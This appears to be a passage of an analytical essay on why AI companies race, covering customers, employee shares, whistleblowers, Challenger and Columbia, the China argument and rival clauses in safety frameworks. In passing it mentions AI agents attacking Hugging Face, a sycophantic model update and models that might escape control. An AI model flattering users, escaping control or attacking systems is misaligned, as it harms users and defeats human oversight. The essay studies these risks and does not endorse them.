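In a companion paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost such a race received about 20% fewer citations than the winners. The biologists they surveyed expected a larger gap. If AI executives also overestimate how much they would lose by coming second, they will hurry more than their own interests require.

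*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Drivers want a lenient test, and the public suffers the pollution. Garages with more local competitors passed a higher share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Some people similarly want a chatbot that never refuses them, and Anthropic says it has lost customers because of its filters against biological weapons. More time for testing wouldn't remove that pressure, because the customer objects to the result of the test.

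Boeing's 737 MAX combined both problems. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing was leaning toward an all-new aircraft, which would not have been ready until about the end of the decade. In 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, told Boeing it was about to place a large order with Airbus. The New York Times later reported that Boeing decided within days to put new engines on the old 737 instead.

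The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Airlines wanted pilots to move from the older 737 without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if it proved necessary. Faulty sensor readings set off the software in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people in total. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

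A congressional investigation in 2020 blamed the 737 MAX crashes partly on pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Boeing was the follower, and it spent almost six years developing the MAX, so the damage came from an early decision about what to build and from promises to customers that made later caution expensive, rather than from skipping the last few weeks of testing. The regulator, which had to approve the aircraft before airlines could fly it, also failed to catch the problem. AI developers mostly don't have to pass such a check.

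### Do customers pay for safety?

Competition could also make products safer, if customers prefer safe ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad advice costs the agency money or damages its reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

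Competing agencies invest more in safety than they would if they cooperated to maximize their joint profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. In an example calculated with Tsoy's formulas, five agencies offer fairly similar services, and each uses about 53% more safety data than would be best for their joint profits. But each uses about 17% less than it would with only one competitor, because it sells less and so has less to gain from each improvement.

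The developer has a weaker incentive because it bears none of the cost of accidents and keeps only part of the value of preventing them. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, keeps half of the value its safety work creates, and needs four times as much data to double the benefit. It then collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and with a single developer, no rival's launch could hurry it. The model gives a reason to expect fewer embarrassing mistakes, but it is weak evidence about whether a leader would delay a dangerous system.

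Business buyers do say they care about safety. Peter Zaffino, the head of the insurer AIG, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he had picked Anthropic for its trustworthiness and accuracy in citing sources. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large businesses. However, Anthropic had also sped up AIG's work 8 to 10 times in an 18-month pilot, and many other customers came for Claude's skill at programming. An insurer that wants accurate citations is paying for reliability, which a company can improve without making its model harder to misuse.

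Individual users seem less willing to wait. *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them"), a 2026 article in InfoQ's Chinese edition, collected hostile replies from users after Anthropic announced its training delay that November. They called the safety measures theater or an attempt to shut out competitors. The article also reported that Anthropic had held back some new models until it improved its filters against misuse, and that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety requirements. But people who comment on executives' posts aren't typical customers, and complaining is easier than canceling a subscription. Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and they had less reason to mind a late model as long as the one they were using still worked.

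## Do the people inside the companies want speed?

A company depends on its employees to do the work, and the best AI researchers can easily find another job. An executive who favors caution may therefore struggle to hold them back if they want to move fast. Employees have reasons to want speed, since they own shares, they build careers on successful launches, and many enjoy making a stronger model. But they also know more than outsiders about what the models can do, which has led some to ask for a slower pace.

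### Shares worth $44 million per employee

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and 1.1 billion other share awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average. Fore (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*) valued these holdings at $232 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Most employees have less, because at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more each, and some of the stock probably belongs to people who have left.

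Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic pays base salaries of more than $400,000, so the average employee gains or loses about a year's salary each time the share price moves by 1%. This gives one engineer little reason to hurry, since a single person's work barely affects the price, but it matters more when somebody proposes a delay. If the staff expect the delay to lower the share price by 5%, they expect to lose about $12 billion between them, which makes it awkward to propose.

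Fore writes that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Anthropic's January decision on its pretraining delay may come only weeks before the average employee can sell $15 million worth of stock, which could add to the awkwardness. But the shares rose on the day Anthropic announced the delay, so employees have no clear reason to expect it to lower the price.

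Wealth can also make people more careful. Someone who already has $10 million can afford to resign on principle, gains less from the next $10 million, and has as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone. According to Fortune, Amodei has worried that such sums would instead make it harder to retain employees who are committed to the company's mission.

The clearest evidence that paying for speed harms safety comes from manual work. *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury* (2012), by Keith Bender, Colin Green and John Heywood, used European survey data to compare workers paid by the piece with other workers. Piece-rate workers were 5 percentage points more likely to be injured, even after allowing for the hazards of the job and how hard people worked. They risked their own bodies, while a careless AI developer mostly endangers other people. But piece rates reward each worker's own speed, while AI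 employees' shares reward the success of the whole company.

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak found in *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015) that companies had more product safety problems when their chief executives received more of their pay in stock options. Options can encourage risk-taking because the holder gains when the share price rises but loses nothing more once it falls below the price at which the option lets them buy. Anthropic's existing options hardly have this effect. The share price would have to fall by more than 96%, from $83, to reach their purchase price of $2.91, so they behave almost like ordinary shares. The link between options and safety problems was also weaker for chief executives who had founded their companies, as Amodei did.

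Shares explain even less in the case of Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI during its year in the lead. Altman told the United States Senate in May 2023 that he owned no equity in the company, though he had a small indirect stake through an investment fund. A rising share price would have added little to his fortune, but he may have wanted speed for other reasons.

### Promotions, discoveries and offers from rivals

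Employees who don't care about the share price may still want a promotion. Michael Lynch, a former Google programmer, wrote in 2018 that the company had refused to promote him because he couldn't measure the value of his maintenance work. He then started choosing projects by how they would look to a promotion committee. A safety tester who spends a month on a model and finds nothing wrong has similar trouble showing the value of that work. But Lynch's essay is one man's complaint about an ordinary software job, and AI companies don't publish promotion rates for testers and product teams. This part of the explanation is therefore plausible but largely untested.

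The scientific appeal of a stronger model is better documented, at least in researchers' own words. In 2015 The New Yorker reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then at Google, why he continued research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He left Google in 2023 so he could warn freely about AI.

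Some researchers now enjoy their discoveries less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find but wrote, "Right now I kind of wish it was harder."

A company that slows down alone also risks losing ambitious researchers to one that doesn't. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta has offered researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere pay packages of $100 million or more. OpenAI could help its staff resist such offers by letting them sell shares for cash. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. OpenAI had allowed them to sell more than $10 billion, so many evidently preferred to keep their shares and bet on further growth.

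Researchers might leave a company that stopped training for a year, because they would have less to work on and their shares might lose value. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, which is too short to test this.

### The letter that brought Altman back

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft unless the board resigned. The employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares to investors at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times its valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned.

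The letter can't show how much the money mattered. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, later said that employees had come to believe the company would collapse without him. She said some of them wanted the money from the share sale, others loved their team, and some feared what Altman would do if they opposed him. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike and had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter too.

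The letter was also about who should run OpenAI, and it didn't mention a faster schedule. It is better evidence of the power employees have when nearly all of them act together than of a desire for speed.

### How departures change a company

Cautious employees may leave, so that those who remain want speed more than the original staff did. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that they had reached a breaking point. He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to 16. This is one critic's count, and many other people left OpenAI that year, so it doesn't prove that cautious employees left faster than the rest.

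Even if cautious researchers quit more often, a company's overall mix of views also changes slowly. Suppose a fifth of a company's researchers want more caution, and 20% of them quit each year compared with 10% of their colleagues. If the company replaces everyone who leaves, and a fifth of the new hires also want more caution, the cautious share falls to 16% after three years and eventually to 11%. In a company that doubles its staff every year, the views of new employees matter far more than who quits.

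The effect of a departure also depends on where the person goes. Leike moved from one developer to another, so the industry kept a cautious researcher. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, left AI altogether in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Axios reported. Hubinger stayed, saying he believed the company was trying its best. People with the same fear can therefore make opposite choices, and those who stay may help make a fast company somewhat safer.

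### What employees risk by speaking

A company's staff may be unhappy even if few of them complain. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and had threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

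Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents containing the threat, some with his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. But for years, including the company's year in the lead, the terms may have kept some former employees from criticizing it publicly.

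The next month 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter about the risks of AI and the difficulty of discussing them. AI for Less Suffering summarizes its four demands: companies should not forbid criticism about risks, should provide a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns, should support open criticism, and should not punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

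OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 raised the same problem. OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that it had fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

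The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. The company had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Their letter said Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

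OpenAI hasn't said what information they shared or how, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if the three broke rules that the company needs to protect its secrets, their dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking, because those employees don't know exactly what the three were fired for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak".

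### Challenger and Columbia

Investigators have reconstructed in detail how two groups of worried engineers failed to get a delay. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. They didn't want to fly below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight, and the forecast was far colder than that.

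A NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers then left the call to talk privately. One told the head of engineering to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Four managers voted to approve the launch, and the engineers who knew the seals did not get a vote. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next day, killing all seven people on board.

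The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to please a major customer. It also blamed NASA's flight schedule. The agency had flown nine missions in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

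The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers and engineers had gradually come to accept seal damage as normal because earlier flights had come back safely with it, and that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. AI developers could similarly become used to small containment failures.

Columbia's engineers had more time to raise concerns but said less. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers asked three times for images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain any. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" but didn't send it. The shuttle broke up on its return, again killing seven people.

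NASA was then trying to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The investigation board found that this deadline had influenced safety decisions. It also found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. Rocha's colleagues couldn't prove it was unsafe without the images they had asked for. OpenAI's testers had a milder version of this problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

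The shuttle comparison fits AI companies only partly. According to Mills, several employees of leading developers feel that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are, as Feynman found NASA's managers had. But NASA's managers sincerely thought a disaster was very unlikely, while some of the people who run AI companies say publicly that the danger is large. In September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If he means it, better reports from his engineers wouldn't be enough to change the schedule.

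### Employees who ask for a slower pace

In July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. A GitHub user saved the list of signatures the day it appeared (akrolsmir, 2026). It had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and the signers included people who work on pretraining as well as safety researchers. The total later rose to 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

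Employees had little to fear from signing the petition. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, both their companies endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Axios reported. Even so, only a minority signed. Mowshowitz reprints estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind. Those estimates rest on rough counts from LinkedIn, and people who didn't sign may have been busy or wanted a stronger text.

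The petition asks for the ability to slow down later, but The Decoder noted that its signers disagree. One OpenAI signer, Vie McCoy, opposes stopping development. Another, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

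Mills reported that by November many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some insiders thought the companies should stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but few compared with the two companies' combined workforce of over 15,000. Some of those who oppose releasing a model would still use it internally, which needn't slow research.

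Being careful can also help a company recruit. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies almost always take more interest in it once a few candidates have done so. He calls this a "race to the top".

He gives no names or numbers, but the movement of staff is consistent with his account. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. But they may have moved for the money, since Anthropic's valuation was rising fast, or because they liked its programming tools.

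Competition for recruits need not slow anyone down, because recruits may admire a practice that adds no delay, such as publishing safety research. If a company's reputation for caution attracts talented people, it even helps the company build stronger models sooner. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

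### Who sets the pace?

Press reports about AI companies describe several disagreements over speed in which employees were on one side and executives on the other.

| Dispute | Who wanted to go faster | Who wanted more time or resources for safety | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA, 2021 | Two of its engineers | Executives | Google held the model back, and the engineers left |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024 | Executives | Leike and his team | The team never got its promised computing power |
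| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Testers who offered to finish in 72 hours | Amodei | Anthropic took almost a week |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Executives | Some employees | OpenAI released the model |

Executives got their way in all four disputes, whether they wanted more speed or less. Journalists hear mostly about open conflicts, and employees probably influence many smaller decisions that nobody reports. But these cases don't support the idea that impatient researchers force reluctant executives to hurry.

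Employees can sometimes force their company to be more careful. In 2018 Google was helping the American military use AI to analyze drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and around a dozen resigned. In June of that year, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract.

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" asks nothing of its signers' employers. Many signers think a company that slows down alone will only fall behind, so they may see no point in demanding it. Their shares and careers also give them reasons not to demand it. But about 550 people at Anthropic, roughly a tenth of the company, had signed by the evening the petition appeared. If that many employees threatened to leave over the next training run, executives would find it hard to ignore them.

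## Do leaders believe that staying ahead is the safer course?

A leader with patient investors and loyal users may still hurry, because it thinks the world will be safer if it reaches powerful AI first. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff know what is at stake but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

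### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI began with this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

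Altman didn't write the email for publication, so it is better evidence of his beliefs than a speech would be. But he wanted Musk's support, and Musk was already worried about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Altman therefore had a reason to stress the danger of Google winning.

OpenAI's founders soon applied the argument to one another. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. They said that for the same reason they didn't want OpenAI to have a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Musk left the board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he incorporated xAI the same month. By then Amodei and his co-founders had also left OpenAI to start their own company.

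Each of these companies can now say that it has to stay ahead of the others for everyone's sake. At most one of them can be the most careful, so by their own reasoning the rest should let that one win. OpenAI accepted something like this in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI isn't known to have acted on that promise.

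People outside the leading companies are less inclined to trust any of them with the job. The French developer Mistral told Axios in a statement that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic describes its own strategy as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. The online commenter kouteiheika similarly objects to this passage, and thinks the real danger is that a few powerful people will keep the technology to themselves.

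### The race to the top

Amodei puts more weight on influencing the industry than on winning the race. In his November essay, he denies that the "race to the top" means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Apart from the effect of competition for recruits, he expects other companies to adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and he hopes its detailed reports on risk will help the public oversee the industry.

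Amodei thinks Anthropic needs to be near the front for the race to the top to work. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that the forces involved are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. Calvin had complained about a blunter remark that Anthropic made after the White House Accord, "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, and he wrote in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind.

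The history of safety frameworks supports the footnote. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead. OpenAI published its own framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. So Anthropic set its best-known example while it was behind. A company probably has to be close enough to the front for its rivals to notice what it does, but that only justifies staying within a few months of the leader, not overtaking it.

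In a long and mostly critical post, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the added precautions don't make up for the added speed.

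The belief can also change the people who hold it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes two years at Anthropic that ended in about August 2026. By this account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. Employees who think their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so they find it easier to justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed that any decision that risked falling behind needed such a strong case. This is one person's account, but Zarkesh has no obvious reason to invent the change and still believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world.

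### When would hurrying be safer?

Suppose a leader that hurries has an 80% chance of finishing first, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it does. A less careful rival would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it finished first, so the total risk is 22%. If the leader uses its lead to be more careful, its chance of finishing first falls to 60%, but its own risk falls to 10%. The total risk is then 18%, so the leader should slow down even though its rival is now three times as dangerous as it is.

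The table shows how the total changes with the rival's risk and with how much the leader can achieve in the extra time.

| Rival's risk of disaster | Leader hurries | Leader slows down and cuts its own risk to 10% | Leader slows down and cuts its own risk only to 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 14% | 19% |
| 30% | 22% | 18% | 23% |
| 60% | 28% | 30% | 35% |

With these invented numbers, hurrying is safer only if the rival is far more dangerous than the leader or if the leader can do little with the time gained by slowing down. Amodei has claimed the first about China and the second about the models of 2023.

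### The China argument

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to take alignment risks that American companies are carefully avoiding. He thinks that if those projects got through the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. Anthropic made a similar case in a May 2026 paper about two possible futures for 2028, and concluded that the main task for America and its allies is to avoid "squandering" their advantage.

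Anthropic's preferred way to protect that advantage is to restrict chip exports. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's national security policy work, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, but no more. By his reasoning, competition with China limits how long a leader can wait, but doesn't justify refusing a short delay. Nor does it justify Anthropic hurrying past OpenAI, because the United States would be just as far ahead of China with either company in front.

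Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has left out most of the steps between a better model and military domination. An army of drones also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained units, and China is strong in manufacturing. He also says Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. That seems unfair, since Amodei mentions both dangers and says that Chinese AI would be a threat of the second kind if China kept control of it. Bauschard's warning about provocation is harder to answer. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were about to reach AGI. A larger American lead could make that more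 likely.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the goal of staying ahead of China and asks what it requires. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which Parrack considers more important than a few months' lead in research. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so Parrack estimates that the American company's research would be about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models.

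At that speed, the United States could rebuild a lead it gave up. If it gave up a six-month lead completely and then returned to full speed, it would be six months ahead again in under seven months. It could also slow its research to China's pace and use the spare computing power elsewhere. Suppose China had 1 unit of computing power, the United States had 9, and each spent 0.5 on research. The United States would have 8.5 left for businesses, defense and safety work, and China would have 0.5.

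These figures hold only if export limits work and China does not steal or copy what American companies discover. Parrack says the American lead is illusory if another country can take the weights overnight, but treats this as a reason to slow down and improve security. Slowing down might not even lose much time, since accidents have already forced OpenAI to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also argued in 2025 that model quality depends mainly on computing power, in which America is far ahead.

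Other writers doubt that the argument's supporters are consistent. *America First* points out that people who fear China will overtake the United States sometimes also argue that China is far behind. In July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter export controls and warned that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In November Amodei said the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Both statements can be true if China is catching up mainly by copying, but each suited what the company was asking for at the time. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy papers to religious doctrine, which believers hold despite all contrary evidence.

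### President Trump's stance

Donald Trump answered calls for a slowdown in September 2026 with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). Some commentators agreed, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Others thought the US could have both safety and a lead. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that this would require the government to make a serious effort to secure equivalent restraint from China.

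Trump's words didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from slowing down that fall, but he can make it harder for companies to slow down together. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support, since competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. A president who sees a slower pace as losing has little reason to give that support. Without it, companies can only pause alone, which they say achieves little.

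But he has not opposed every precaution. The White House published the voluntary accord two weeks later, and Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### "What would you do with the extra time?"

Amodei questioned the pause proposed in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so slowing down to study their alignment seemed to him like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight, and now believes that even an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well.

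OpenAI had a different reason not to wait. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that many people at the company thought it safest to reach AGI soon and then advance slowly. If developers waited while the world's stock of chips grew, someone might later use all of those chips at once and make a sudden leap. But a year later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would add to the stock that made waiting dangerous. So his fear of a sudden leap can't have been the company's main concern.

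Amodei's argument is better, but it covers only part of what a developer could have done in 2023. The open letter's signers wanted to use the six months for shared safety rules and outside audits as well as research. Amodei now says that more time for public debate about AI is surely a good thing, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too. A company also does not need a powerful model before it can protect its computers. Some of the work that Anthropic is doing during its present delay, such as replacing suppliers' software with its own, could have started years ago. Starting early matters even more if Lifland is right that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years.

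The argument also never stops applying, because researchers will always learn more from next year's model than from this year's. Anyone who relies on it has to say when the waiting should stop. Amodei did so in September 2026. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI agents could behave. He probably believed his earlier argument, whether or not it was right, because he changed his mind in public, for reasons that readers can check, and his company then delayed its training.

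### Rivals in the safety frameworks

Developers have written their worries about less careful rivals into their own rules.

| Framework | What the developer may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions substantially | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself | When another developer passes a dangerous level of capability, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
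| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Reconsider whether to adopt its planned protections | When other developers don't adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its safeguards | When another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

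These clauses make some sense for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that helps people build weapons, a second company prevents little harm by withholding its own. They make much less sense for models that might escape control, because a second such model adds its own risk. If two models each have an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. And when several developers have such clauses, the actions of the least careful one can allow all the others to lower their standards.

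In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if the company stopped while "less careful actors plowed ahead", according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*. Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay also quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't start the wider public discussion that is missing.

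The change follows from the belief that a careful developer should stay in front. Under the 2023 policy, only a looming global catastrophe could justify loosening the rules because of another developer. By 2026, the existence of less careful competitors was enough. The remaining promise has rarely applied, because a competitor is usually close.

Its reasoning now looks too pessimistic. OpenAI announced a similar step within hours of Anthropic's announcement in November, so one company's pause can evidently do more than change who leads, at least when its main rival is also worried.

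### How large a lead is enough?

A company that wants a lead for the sake of safety should have some idea of when it would use that lead to slow down. Governments have sometimes set no limit on the lead they want, so no lead is large enough to justify slowing down. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

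No leading developer seems to have published how many months of lead would make it slow down. Anthropic's current policy refers only to a "significant" lead. CA23 infers from the company's behavior that it intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. But CA23 argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead by then. Rivals may catch up while a company waits for the most dangerous moment to use its lead.

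Amodei came closest to giving a figure in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that if democracies had a clear lead as they approached very powerful AI, they might use part of it to learn how models work inside. He hoped export controls would provide a lead of one or two years, and thought this could decide whether the research succeeded in time. He now estimates the lead over China at about half that.

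So he said in advance what the lead was for, and his company has since used some of it to delay pretraining. It is less clear what would persuade him to use the rest. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it.

### Belief or excuse?

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They urge people to oppose what they call a "reckless attempt to amass power", which they say the company justifies as being for everyone's benefit. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports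 that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). This is a charge of self-deception, which is harder to disprove than a charge of lying. The signers range from campaigners for a pause to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They all distrust Anthropic but disagree about what it should do instead.

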